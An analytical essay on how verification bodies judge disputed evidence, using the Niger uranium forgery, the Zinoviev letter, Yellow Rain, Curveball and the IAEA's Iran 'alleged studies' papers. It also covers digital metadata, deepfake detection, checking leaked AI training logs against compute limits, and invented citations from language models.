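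The IAEA had given the Americans its finding on 3 March, 27 days after receiving the papers. On 11 March the CIA wrote in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that it did not dispute the finding. In April the CIA recalled its three reports based on the foreign service's information.

The finding also weakened what had looked like independent support. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. According to the Office of the Vice President, Baute later explained to the US mission in Vienna that the French had based their initial assessment on the same papers. Asking the French which documents they had seen might have revealed this circular reporting months earlier.

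IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) calls the specific allegations based on the forgery unfounded, but adds that this did not automatically mean Iraq had never sought to import uranium. A little other evidence came from a former prime minister of Niger, who had told an American envoy that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation wanted to expand commercial relations. The former prime minister took this to mean trade in yellowcake and did not pursue it. By June 2003 the CIA no longer thought it had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

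It is less clear who made the papers, though two unproven accounts point to people at Niger's embassy in Rome. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Fake document tied to Niger Embassy*, a source close to the UN investigation suspected someone there who wanted quick money. Truthdig's *'Forgers' of Niger Uranium Contract Named* repeats a *Sunday Times* report that blamed two embassy employees.

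### Why others missed it

Baute's explanation, that analysts shaped their work "to please the level above", is his own interpretation, and he was outside the national services that had handled the papers. The US Department of Energy's behaviour gives it some support. Its experts doubted the main evidence that Iraq had revived its programme, a purchase of aluminium tubes, but the department endorsed the conclusion anyway, partly because of the Niger reports. One of its analysts denied any political pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

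A wish to please superiors is only part of the explanation. INR put its dissent in writing, and the CIA got the uranium line removed from the October speech. According to the Senate committee, INR's objection was misplaced partly because of haste. The CIA's analysts did not receive a translation until 7 February, and it did not reproduce the errors of grammar and format that showed the originals were forged. To avoid repeating this, an agency should require someone to examine the original document, in its original language, before anyone quotes it.

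### Digital files

Many leaked documents now arrive as files, which have no ink or paper to test. They may carry metadata, such as the author's user name, the software that created the file and the time of the last change. If a report is dated March but its metadata lists a software version released in June, the report may be forged, or someone may have resaved a genuine file. Metadata that fits the report's stated origin and date proves little, because anyone can edit metadata with free tools.

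A file's history is harder to fake when other people hold parts of it. An email may survive on the sender's server, on the recipient's server and in backups, and a forger would have to alter every copy. An examiner would therefore much prefer a complete copy of a disk, including deleted drafts and system logs, to a single file. But a source in danger may be able to bring only the single file, and may have good reason to strip its metadata first, because it could contain her user name.

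Content credentials are meant to record a file's history from the beginning. Under an open technical standard, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed a file, and signs the record digitally so that later changes can be detected. Most files have no such record, and a screenshot or an upload to a website can remove one, so a missing record is little evidence of forgery. A valid record also doesn't prove that the scene was real, because someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a good screen.

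Without a record of origin, examiners have to look for signs of AI generation in the content itself. People are not good at this. In an online quiz that Microsoft researchers reported in 2025, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments of whether images were real or generated. They were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits and struggled with landscapes, which are closer to the photographs of suspected sites that an examiner might receive. If they mistook real images for generated ones as often as the reverse, one person's verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. A trained examiner with more time should do better.

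Software can do better on the kinds of fake it was built to catch, but it often does badly on new ones. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set released in 2025, consists of real and fake material that circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors ranked its fakes above its genuine items less reliably than they had on earlier test sets, with scores 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Image generators have improved since both studies, so inspectors should not assume these results still hold.

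An AI-generated contract or memo is mostly text on a plain background, so it may have no strange shadows or hands to notice. The wording is also weak evidence of forgery, because an official may have used a language model to draft or translate a genuine memo. Even if a detector correctly flags the text as machine-written, the inspector still needs to know whether the ministry issued the memo.

A language model would have caught many of the mistakes in the Niger papers for the forger. It could have checked the weekday, corrected the spelling and suggested the right foreign minister. As such errors become rarer, provenance and records the forger can't control will matter more.

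### Leaked AI material

An insider at an AI company might bring a regulator a model's weights, its training logs or invoices for chips. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. Unlike most leaked documents, weights can be tested by running them, preferably on a computer cut off from any network. If the model can do what the insider claims, the capability is real and not a forger's invention.

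Running the model does not show who trained it. A hoaxer could take weights that another company had published, train them a little further and present the result as a secret project. The examiner should therefore compare the file with published models, because large blocks of nearly identical numbers would suggest a common origin. If the accused company offers a related model to the public, she can also compare how the two respond to unusual prompts. Even a model unrelated to any known one could have been stolen from a third party.

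Logs are easier to invent, since a short program can produce thousands of lines of convincing training data. But they contain quantities that have to fit together. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose that an invented log records a model that uses 200 billion parameters, or weights, for each token and learns from 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the log also lists 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a training time of five days, each chip would have had to perform about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ at most, even with the fast 8-bit arithmetic that some developers use, so the figures in the log cannot all be true.

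A forger who knew the formula would have written 35 days, which implies a believable 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second from each chip. To test that version, the examiner needs evidence the forger did not write. Ten thousand H100s with their servers and cooling might draw around 14 megawatts, so the electricity supplier's meter should show a large and fairly steady load for those 35 days. If the insider also brings saved copies of the model from different stages of training, the examiner can run them and check whether their error rates match those in the log.

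An invoice's contents reveal even less about whether it is forged. Its form and arithmetic may be perfect because the forger copied a real one. It becomes useful if it lists the chips' serial numbers, because the manufacturer should have a record of those chips, the carrier of the shipment and a bank of the payment. A serial number that the manufacturer never issued would be strong evidence of forgery. If all the records agree, the examiner has good evidence that someone bought the chips, but she still has to find out where they are and how they are being used.

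## How false material enters official records

The forged Niger papers contributed to a claim in a presidential speech, but false material can also enter official files without a forgery. An informant may invent a story, or investigators may misread real evidence. Officials may also remove the caveats from a properly hedged report as they pass it up, until a minister states as fact what an analyst only thought possible. Misreadings and lost caveats can occur without anyone lying, so a search for a culprit can miss them.

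### A forged letter

In October 1924 Britain's first Labour government had just lost a vote of confidence and faced an election. On 8 October the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), Britain's foreign intelligence agency, received the text of a letter to the Communist Party of Great Britain. Its supposed author was Grigori Zinoviev, head of the Communist International, or Comintern, which spread Soviet propaganda abroad. According to The Spectator's *The Zinoviev Letter*, the letter instructed British communists to stir up insurrection among soldiers and munitions workers while publicly supporting a trade treaty with the Soviet Union and a large loan to it, both controversial policies for Labour.

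The text of the Zinoviev letter came from the SIS station in Riga, which had supplied Comintern papers before. FCDO Historians' *A most extraordinary and mysterious business*, the Foreign Office's own history of the affair, mentions an earlier paper that was probably authentic, since the Comintern's files contain a copy. The Comintern did send such letters to communist parties around the world. On the later NATO scale, the letter might have earned a B2, meaning a usually reliable source and probably true information. But a competent forger would try to make a letter look that credible, and there were many forgers. The Spectator's *Did the notorious Zinoviev letter ever exist* (2018) describes forgeries sponsored by the Soviet regime and others by fraudsters who sold to any intelligence service or newspaper that would pay.

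The Foreign Office was still considering its response to the Zinoviev letter on 24 October, when it learned that newspapers had a copy and would publish it the next morning. An official report from that November, held in The National Archives' *Zinoviev letter*, includes a complaint that the people who had this copy never asked government departments for their views on it. The Daily Mail ran the story four days before the vote, under a headline about a "Civil War Plot".

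Zinoviev objected at once. The University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter* includes his telegram to Britain's trade unions, received on 26 October, which called the letter a crude forgery and an "election manoeuvre". His denial was weak evidence, because he would have denied a genuine letter too. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, agreed to an inquiry into whether the letter was genuine, but it could not reach a firm conclusion before he left office. On 17 November, after the Conservatives had won the election, a Foreign Office official, William Strang, wrote a note on the arguments that the letter was a forgery.

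Two large government inquiries followed, in the late 1960s and the late 1990s. Gill Bennett, then the Foreign Office's chief historian, carried out the second. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter*, she says the letter was probably a forgery, but nobody has been able to prove who wrote it. Over 75 years of intermittent inquiry, the official record moved from uncertainty about whether the letter was forged to a judgement that it probably was. The 1924 report had found no support for the claim that a department leaked it. Bennett has no doubt that right-wing interests leaked and exploited the letter, and she cannot rule out that British intelligence officers were involved. She also thinks it did not cost Labour the election, because Labour gained a million votes and the reunited Conservatives would have won anyway.

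### Real evidence, misread

On 13 September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi (Tucker 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*). The accusation implied that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons.

The charge began with refugees, many of them Hmong, a highland people of Laos, some of whom had fought in a secret army run by the CIA. The refugees described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain and killed people, and they handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. In 1978 the US embassy in Bangkok labelled such accounts raw information rather than confirmed fact. In 1981 a laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding trichothecenes, a group of fungal toxins, in samples from the supposed attacks.

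A government scientist raised doubts about the findings before Haig spoke. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reports that on 31 August 1981 Richard Burt, a State Department official, asked her to prepare them for publication. She protested that this would be "ill advised" because nobody had confirmed the tests, but Burt overruled her and sent her report to Haig.

Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, reconstruct what happened next from declassified files. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, looked at a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mainly pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined 100 or more samples, and all of them were mainly pollen. In response, American officials changed their description of the weapon. At a press briefing that November, an Army intelligence analyst said that the pollen helped carry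 the poison into the lungs, and called it a "very clever mixture".

Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, then found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mixture, even on the same leaf, which made little sense for a weapon manufactured in the Soviet Union. In April 1983 Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, heard a description of the spots and concluded that they were bee faeces. He and Meselson went to Thailand the following March with a local bee expert. They watched bees near Chiang Mai leave their nests and cover an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. The bees flew too high to be easily seen, so someone below could have blamed the spots on a passing aircraft.

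The toxin results also proved unreliable. The Minnesota laboratory had worked for years with much larger quantities of the same poisons, so traces on its equipment could have contaminated the samples. The US Army's laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. Porton Down tested about 70 samples, including blood and urine, and found none either.

A 1987 report from the US military's medical intelligence centre lists Minnesota's results for 146 controls, people tested for comparison with the alleged victims, and marks 24 of them (16%) as positive. The laboratory had earlier reported positives in nearly 40% of some 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. If both figures are right, a positive result was only about 2.4 times as likely in a sample from an alleged victim as in a control. Even that may overstate the test's value, because Army experiments on monkeys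 suggested that blood tests would work for only about six hours after exposure, and refugees usually took weeks to reach Thailand.

The interviews had been flawed from the start. In 1979 an Army team's interpreters selected only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and its questionnaire began with a question about their health "prior to this incident". A joint State and Defense Department team worked more carefully in Thailand from late 1983 to 1986, questioning witnesses again and looking for others who had been in the same place. A man who had reportedly seen attacks now said he had only heard about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, and had seen none.

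The team sent its findings to Washington in telegrams that the government did not publish. Outsiders learned of them through freedom of information requests, which began to produce documents in 1986. Meanwhile, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) point out in *Yellow Rain* that the administration had put the accusation into a 1984 presidential report to Congress and was still repeating it in 1987. Scientists identified the spots 19 months after Haig's speech, but the US government had still not withdrawn the charge when Meselson and Robinson reviewed the affair in 2008.

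Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used chemical or biological weapons in Laos or Cambodia, apart from riot-control agents. They had been leading critics of the allegation since the early 1980s, and some specialists consider the question more open. In *Yellow Rain* (2022), Katz and Singer draw on 8,529 pages of declassified US documents. They note that the bee explanation does not cover the related claims about Afghanistan, where no such bee flights are known. Showing that the spots were bee faeces is also easier than showing that no attack took place. Still, investigators never recovered a chemical munition, although rockets came up in more than half of the 60 interviews that Haig's department summarised in 1982.

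### An invented witness

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum abroad and said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, records that he described seven production units, three of them already in operation. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the US Defense Intelligence Agency that collected reports from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 of his reports.

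President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to examine such failures, and its *Case Study* explains how the reports gained acceptance. The foreign intelligence service refused to let Americans question Curveball, claiming that he would not talk to them and that he spoke no English. Defense HUMINT considered itself a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether the information was believable. If they believed it, Defense HUMINT regarded the source as validated, in effect giving him the same grade as the information. The CIA's analysts believed the reports because they were detailed, technically sound and consistent with what the analysts already suspected.

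Several people noticed problems. In May 2000 an American official was allowed to meet Curveball to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The official found that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English. By early 2001 the foreign intelligence service was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. Images of one site showed a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly took, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool them. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

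That autumn a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up, but that his service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. The division chief passed this on without much urgency. He assumed that the case for mobile laboratories had plenty of other support.

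Curveball was very nearly the only source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas earlier estimates had judged that it could have them. It attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied one report each. The CIA already considered one of the three a fabricator, and another retracted his story a year later.

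The argument was sharpest at a CIA meeting on 19 December. One of the division chief's subordinates said that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had visited the places he described. She also observed that he had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement than after he had permission to stay. A biological weapons analyst defended him just as strongly. The aide who had called the meeting sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as "master" of the case.

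Investigators in Iraq finally settled the matter. They found that Curveball's office had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. The supposed designers of the laboratories did not know who he was. He claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad. By the end of October 2003, the analysts who had done this work believed his reporting was "all false".

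The CIA took another seven months to withdraw Curveball's reporting. Some analysts said managers worried about how a retreat would look to the agency's leaders and the White House. The agency's inspector general attributed the delay more to other causes, including disagreements among analysts and a wish to question Curveball first. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The CIA recalled his reports in May, more than four years after the first of them. It hypothesised that he had lied to win permanent asylum.

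### Doubts that never reached the speaker

Colin Powell, Secretary of State under President Bush, was due to present the American case against Iraq to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He and his staff spent days trying to remove weak claims from the draft. The Los Angeles Times article *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq* describes a memo of 31 January in which State Department analysts objected to 38 claims. Powell's team removed or changed 28 of them.

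Some CIA officers doubted Curveball, but accounts differ on whether their doubts reached the agency's leaders. On 27 January the CIA station in the country handling him warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify his information. The division chief told the WMD Commission that he had crossed out the Curveball material in a draft of the speech and had told the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, that the source might be a fabricator. He also said he had mentioned problems with the reporting to the director, George Tenet, by phone the night before the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet remembered no such warnings, and McLaughlin recalled strong assurances from the analyst who believed Curveball.

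The commission could not fully reconcile these accounts, but it was confident that McLaughlin had heard about the doubts in some form. It found that criticism of Curveball became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the chain of command. For example, the aide began the memo about the December meeting by writing that US agencies had judged Curveball credible after an "exhaustive review". The aide mentioned only later, in a list of questions and answers, that the service handling him might be lowering its own assessment.

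The October estimate had already misled people by calling Curveball "credible", apparently because the equipment he described would work. A reader who did not know this would think he was trustworthy. If the estimate had described his account as "technically plausible, from a man we have not been allowed to question", Powell might have asked more about him.

Others thought a warning would make no difference. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reports that the official who had met Curveball raised his concerns with the CIA repeatedly. On 4 February the deputy head of its Iraqi weapons task force replied by email that the war would happen "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But the deputy head evidently believed that the decision had been made and that the people in charge had little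 interest in whether the source was right.

Powell's account of the mobile laboratories relied on the same four sources as the October estimate, including the known fabricator. In May 2004, 15 months later, he admitted that the sourcing had been wrong and in some cases "deliberately misleading". In July the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA should have alerted him to the problems with these sources. According to Milestone Documents' *Opening Remarks on Intelligence Reform to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee*, he told senators he was distressed that some intelligence officials had known the sourcing was suspect when he had not.

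### Why doubts arrive too late

In each of these affairs, somebody wanted proof by a particular date. An editor had four days until an election, and Haig and Powell had speeches to give. Deadlines favour a claim's supporters, who can hand over what is already in the file, over its doubters, who usually need time to investigate. Officials can reduce this advantage by checking a claim before they make it, as Burt's scientist wanted.

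The people judging the evidence could not question its source directly. British officials had the text of a letter but did not know who wrote it, American doctors spoke to refugees through interpreters, and CIA analysts read summaries of what Curveball had told another intelligence service. Secrecy makes some of this unavoidable, but the WMD Commission thought the CIA should have pushed harder for access to Curveball, even if this damaged its relations with that service.

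Repetition then made weak evidence look strong. The commission noted that the president's daily intelligence briefing could have this effect, since several articles on one subject seem to confirm a claim even if they all come from one source. According to a press report quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, a CIA review also found that the agency's analysts had on several occasions mistaken one source's information for that of several.

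A false report may stay in use even after an agency has identified it as false. The known fabricator among Powell's sources had come to Defense HUMINT through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice warning readers about him, but it did not recall his report or attach the warning to it. Anyone who opened the report had to remember the notice and work out that it applied to this source. By July, analysts were citing him again. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check Powell's speech, but did not realise that the information under discussion came from the same man.

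Defense HUMINT later began to reissue such reports with the warning attached, but this does not correct the briefings and speeches that have already used them. When the commission reported in 2005, US agencies still had no electronic system for tracing which sources a finished paper had used. With such a system, an official who withdrew a report could also tell everyone who had relied on it. A verification body could keep such an index from its first day, when it has few files to link.

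### References invented by language models

Language models can add false material to a report without anyone meaning to deceive. If an official asks a model for studies that support a claim, the model may cite a paper that does not exist, with a convincing title and the names of real researchers and a real journal. The false citation is an error rather than a forgery, but the official is still at fault for not checking it.

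An invented reference is much easier to detect than a lying informant because a reader can search for the paper, but the reader has to search before others copy the reference. If two consultancies repeat an AI regulator's citation of a non-existent study, the result is circular reporting.

A reader who finds one invented reference in a report should check all the others and trust its authors less. The claim it was cited for may still be true, as with a forged document. The publisher should mark the correction on the report and notify anyone known to have used it. If the publisher quietly replaces the file, people who saved the old version will keep quoting it.

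### The cases nobody caught

We cannot tell from these affairs how often official records are wrong, because we only know about the errors that somebody found. As an invented example, say an agency holds 1,000 reports and has found ten to be false. If it has checked them all, the error rate is 1%. If it catches only one false report in 20, 200 are false and the rate is 20%.

Few reports get the scrutiny that Curveball's did. The occupation of Iraq allowed investigators to interview his former supervisors, friends and relatives. A similar informant reporting on a country that nobody has invaded might be trusted indefinitely. The exposed cases may therefore overrepresent those that were unusually important or easy to check.

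The warning signs in these cases may also be common in true reports. After the 1991 Gulf War, defectors helped reveal that Iraq's nuclear programme had been far larger than any intelligence service had thought. In August 1995 the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, helped push Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. An agency that rejected every defector with a motive to please his hosts would have lost valuable evidence.

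An agency could estimate a likelihood ratio for each warning sign by checking a random sample of old reports, including ones nobody has questioned, against what has since come to light. Some reports would be impossible to settle, but the rest would give a better estimate of the agency's error rate than a list of scandals would.

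## The disputed documents on Iran's nuclear work

No investigators have had the access to Iran that the occupation gave investigators in Iraq. In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of papers that appeared to record Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. When it issued its final assessment of Iran's past activities ten years later, it still had not declared the papers authentic or forged.

### What the papers described

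The IAEA calls the collection the "alleged studies" documentation. IAEA (2011) described more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, mostly about work in 2002 and 2003. Some documents concerned "green salt", a uranium compound that can be turned into metal or into the gas that enrichment plants use. Others dealt with high explosives, including detonators precise enough to set off several charges at almost the same time. A large part covered Project 111, in which six groups of engineers studied how to fit a spherical payload into the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile. They worked through at least 14 versions of the design.

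The papers are most incriminating if these projects were parts of a single programme. On the agency's reading, Iran would have enriched the uranium at an undisclosed plant, converted it to metal and put it in the new warhead. In May 2008 the agency could not yet show Iran any document linking the uranium work to the missile work, though it saw such documents later.

Experts from countries that had not supplied the papers helped the agency work out what the missile was meant to carry. The firing system could explode the payload in the air, and they ruled out every non-nuclear payload that might need this, including chemical weapons. At a meeting in Tehran that May, Iranian officials agreed that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme. The main question then was whether the papers were genuine.

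It is unclear how the documents left Iran. According to an unnamed official quoted by Common Dreams (2009), the United States first said they came from the laptop of an Iranian participant, then "walked back" that account. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, later suggested that the wife of an Iranian agent of German intelligence had smuggled them out on electronic media. A changing account weakens a document's provenance, but an intelligence service might also change its account to protect whoever brought the document out.

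### Why Iran saw only slides

The IAEA showed Iran some of the material between February and May 2008. In a statement that appears in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, Iran complains that its experts saw the papers only in a PowerPoint presentation and reviewed them in three days. It blames the United States for refusing to let the agency hand over copies.

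ElBaradei (2008) confirmed the substance of this complaint in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*. He said the agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. He thought the investigation would clearly benefit if the supplier released the papers that would not help anyone build a weapon, including those that supposedly linked the three projects.

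Iran replied to the slides with a 117-page assessment. It accepted that some of the people, places and organisations were real, but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated". The IAEA complained that Iran had focused on faults in their form and format. Iran answered that it could not prove a forgery without copies. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agency said it regretted that it could not supply the copies and asked Iran to identify which parts were correct and which were fabricated.

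Even an innocent state might have hesitated to answer this request, because the agency was already citing Iran's admissions as a reason to take the papers seriously. If a forger had built a false story around real names and contracts, each one that Iran confirmed would have made the story more believable. Iran also objected that a full answer would expose secrets about its conventional missiles. The agency offered to discuss ways to protect those secrets.

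### How independent were the sources?

In 2011 the IAEA judged its information on Iran to be "overall, credible", partly because it came from many independent sources. Besides the state that supplied the original documents, more than ten member states had provided information, such as financial records, procurement details and reports of scientists' travel. The agency had also studied satellite images and publications, and had interviewed people involved, including a leading figure in the smuggling network that sold Iran centrifuge technology.

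Information from ten states may not come from ten independent sources, as France's supposed confirmation of the Niger uranium story had shown. The variety of the Iranian evidence is more impressive than the number of states that supplied it. A supplier's sales record or a border officer's note of a traveller would be good evidence if it existed before anyone had seen the alleged studies. The agency did not publish enough detail for outsiders to tell which items met this condition.

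Gareth Porter, an American journalist who has campaigned against the papers in a series of articles, suspects that Israel forged one of the most important additions. The document, which surfaced in early 2008, describes a test of a hemispherical explosive charge suitable for a nuclear weapon. Porter argues in Truthout's *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* that the timing suited Israel, which wanted to discredit a recent American estimate that Iran had stopped its military nuclear work in 2003. David Albright, who headed the Institute for Science and International Security, told Porter that a document the IAEA had obtained in 2008 had "probably" come from Israel. Albright said it had confirmed the trust that Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's head of safeguards, placed in the earlier papers.

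Porter's case for forgery is circumstantial. Israel would have had the same motive to pass on a genuine document and could have timed it the same way. But he has identified a weakness in the corroboration. If the second supplier had read the first supplier's file before producing its own document, the agreement between the file and the document would prove little. The agency could have asked both governments about this.

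Mohamed ElBaradei's doubts deserve more weight than Porter's because he led the agency when it exposed the Niger papers and had access to its files on Iran. Truthout quotes his memoirs: "No one knew if any of this was real." In 2009 Israel gave the agency more documents directly, including two pages about a neutron initiator, the component that starts a bomb's chain reaction. Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer who had led IAEA inspection teams in Iraq, recalled that ElBaradei did not find these pages credible. They had no chain of custody, identifiable source or official markings. This is Kelley's account of ElBaradei's opinion, and Kelley became an outspoken critic of the investigation. The agency did later decide that one of its indicators of work on neutron sources was weaker than it had thought, but it did not specify which.

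### A thousand consistent pages

Iran argued that electronic files were easy to fabricate. The IAEA replied that the Project 111 papers were so comprehensive and complex that they were "not likely to have been the result of forgery or fabrication". The engineers' reports agreed with one another and with other information. Some dimensions in separate documents also matched, so the explosive charge in the 2008 document would have fitted the payload chamber in the missile studies.

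This is a good argument against a forger like the one who wrote the Niger papers, who got a weekday wrong in a dozen pages. It is weaker against a government with engineers and months to work. It also does little to exclude a mixed file, in which someone adds a few false pages to many real ones. The real pages would supply most of the consistency, and the forger would only have to avoid contradicting them.

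The IAEA had a copy of a letter to an Iranian company, Kimia Maadan, with handwritten notes naming people who appeared elsewhere in the alleged studies. The letter itself was not about green salt or missiles. Iran then produced what it said was the original, which had no notes. According to Common Dreams, the agency took the letter's existence as proof of a direct link between the documentation and Iran. Porter rightly objects that a genuine letter does not authenticate notes that somebody may have added to a copy. A senior IAEA official, speaking anonymously, suggested that Iran might have whited out the notes, or that the sender and recipient had each kept an original. He gave no sign that the agency had asked the sender, which might have settled the point.

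The same official conceded that none of the supposedly top-secret papers had a security marking, but said this was "not a killer argument" because the supplying states might have removed the markings. Porter finds it hard to see why they would remove something that helped to prove authenticity. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, suggests a reason: governments often degrade evidence before handing it over, even though this makes it harder to authenticate. The missing markings are therefore weak evidence of forgery, but in 2009 the agency apparently had not asked its suppliers about them. By 2011 it had met several times with the state that supplied the original papers and asked about forensic tests and the underlying sources, but it did not publish the answers.

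Some of the science in the papers was poor. Porter cites a 2006 Washington Post report that none of the missile designs worked in computer simulations at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. The agency itself eventually judged the green salt process technically flawed and inferior to what Iran's declared programme already had. A forger might have made such mistakes, but so might a small military team that was working in secret, away from the country's best chemists, and still revising its designs when the project stopped.

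### What inspectors could check for themselves

The strongest support for the papers came from facts that Iran admitted or inspectors could observe. In 2008 Iran told the agency that it had developed exploding bridgewire detonators, the type in the papers, but for civilian and conventional military uses. It later said that they were meant to prevent accidents with explosives. In 2014 it listed five such accidents, but the agency found that they were from the wrong period and unrelated to the detonator programme. The following year Iran listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran's poor explanations made the papers more believable, although the agency accepted that such detonators have a growing number of ordinary uses.

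Both sides also agreed that a foreign explosives expert had worked in Iran from about 1996. Porter names him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian. The IAEA had information that he had spent much of his career in his home country's nuclear weapons programme. Porter describes him as a specialist in making tiny diamonds with explosives, and Iran gave the same explanation for his visit. Details of the alleged explosive test resembled his published work. The agency treated this as support for the allegation, but Porter points out that a forger could have read the same publications. Danilenko's presence in Iran would help a forger as much as an Iranian bomb designer, so the resemblance does little to show whether the account of the test is genuine or forged.

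The dispute was sharpest over Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. IAEA member states reported that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there in 2000 for explosive tests. Kelley called the date implausible because Danilenko had said he was still designing the chamber that year. Kelley also argued that the experiments would not have needed a chamber. Porter adds that the same state supplied both the explosives document and the chamber report. If so, neither would be good confirmation of the other, but the IAEA attributed the chamber report to more than one member state.

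IAEA inspectors visited Parchin twice in 2005 but did not go to the building later suspected of holding the chamber. When the agency asked to see it in February 2012, satellite images began to show workers altering the site. They covered the building, replaced parts of its walls and roof, demolished five nearby structures and scraped the ground over a wide area. The agency's leaders entered the building in September 2015 and found no chamber. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. Samples contained none of the compounds the agency expected from long-term storage, and newly acquired satellite images supported the earlier signs of a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000.

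These findings answer part of Kelley's objection. They make it more likely that such an object was there in 2000, but they do not show what it was for. The agency found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to establish that anyone had used nuclear material in the building. It concluded that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

Inspectors had more success checking the workshops that had supposedly made parts for Project 111. In October 2015 they visited two and confirmed that the buildings and their capabilities matched the documents. A third had closed, so they saw only a video of its exterior. The visits support the documents but don't prove what the workshops made, because someone who knew Iranian industry well could have named real workshops in a false report.

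### The graph with the wrong units

In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that officials from a country critical of Iran had leaked as evidence of Iranian work on a bomb. Its two curves showed the energy and power of a nuclear explosion over time. Power is the rate at which energy is released, so anyone with the energy curve can calculate the power curve.

Two physicists, Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, did so and found that the curves disagreed. The power should have peaked at about 300 million kilotons a second, but the graph showed 17 trillion, according to their figures as quoted by the partisan blog Moon of Alabama (2012). They called the error nearly millionfold, but these figures differ by a factor of about 57,000. Kelley thought the graph had nothing to do with a bomb. In an email to the website Lobe Log, quoted by Common Dreams (2012), he called it a student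 exercise in calculus "to which someone has attached some meaningless numbers".

An unnamed diplomat defended the graph, telling the Associated Press that the IAEA suspected Iranian scientists had simplified it for officials. He also mentioned a spreadsheet that produced the same yield of 50 kilotons. Butt and a scientist at MIT objected, in an article from the news agency IPS republished by Common Dreams (2012), that the spreadsheet would prove nothing if it merely contained the plotted points. Albright, who also defended the graph, compared it with one from a 1972 paper by American weapons scientists.

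In WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction*, Butt and Dalnoki-Veress concede that a change of units would correct the error they first found, but they still object to the shape of the leaked graph. Its power peaks after about 130 nanoseconds, whereas they would expect 30 to 40 in a real explosion. They also point out that even a perfect match with the 1972 paper could not show who drew the graph. Its mistakes could not show this either, since an Iranian or a forger could have made them through carelessness.

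The episode mattered because a diplomat whom the Associated Press considered neutral said the IAEA had relied on the graph in 2011. Hibbs thinks the agency had probably seen it before the leak and that its staff had argued over whether it was genuine. The 2011 annex did not mention any such argument about particular documents, and gave one verdict, "overall, credible", for all the information. Without a grade for each item, readers could not tell whether the evidence of recent computer modelling was as strong as the evidence about detonators.

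Butt and Dalnoki-Veress want the agency to exclude from its official reports any evidence about which there is "the slightest doubt". This standard is too strict, because hardly any secret document could meet it and the agency would have to keep silent about a strong case made up of individually uncertain pieces. It would be enough for the agency to state which pieces are uncertain and how the conclusion would change without them.

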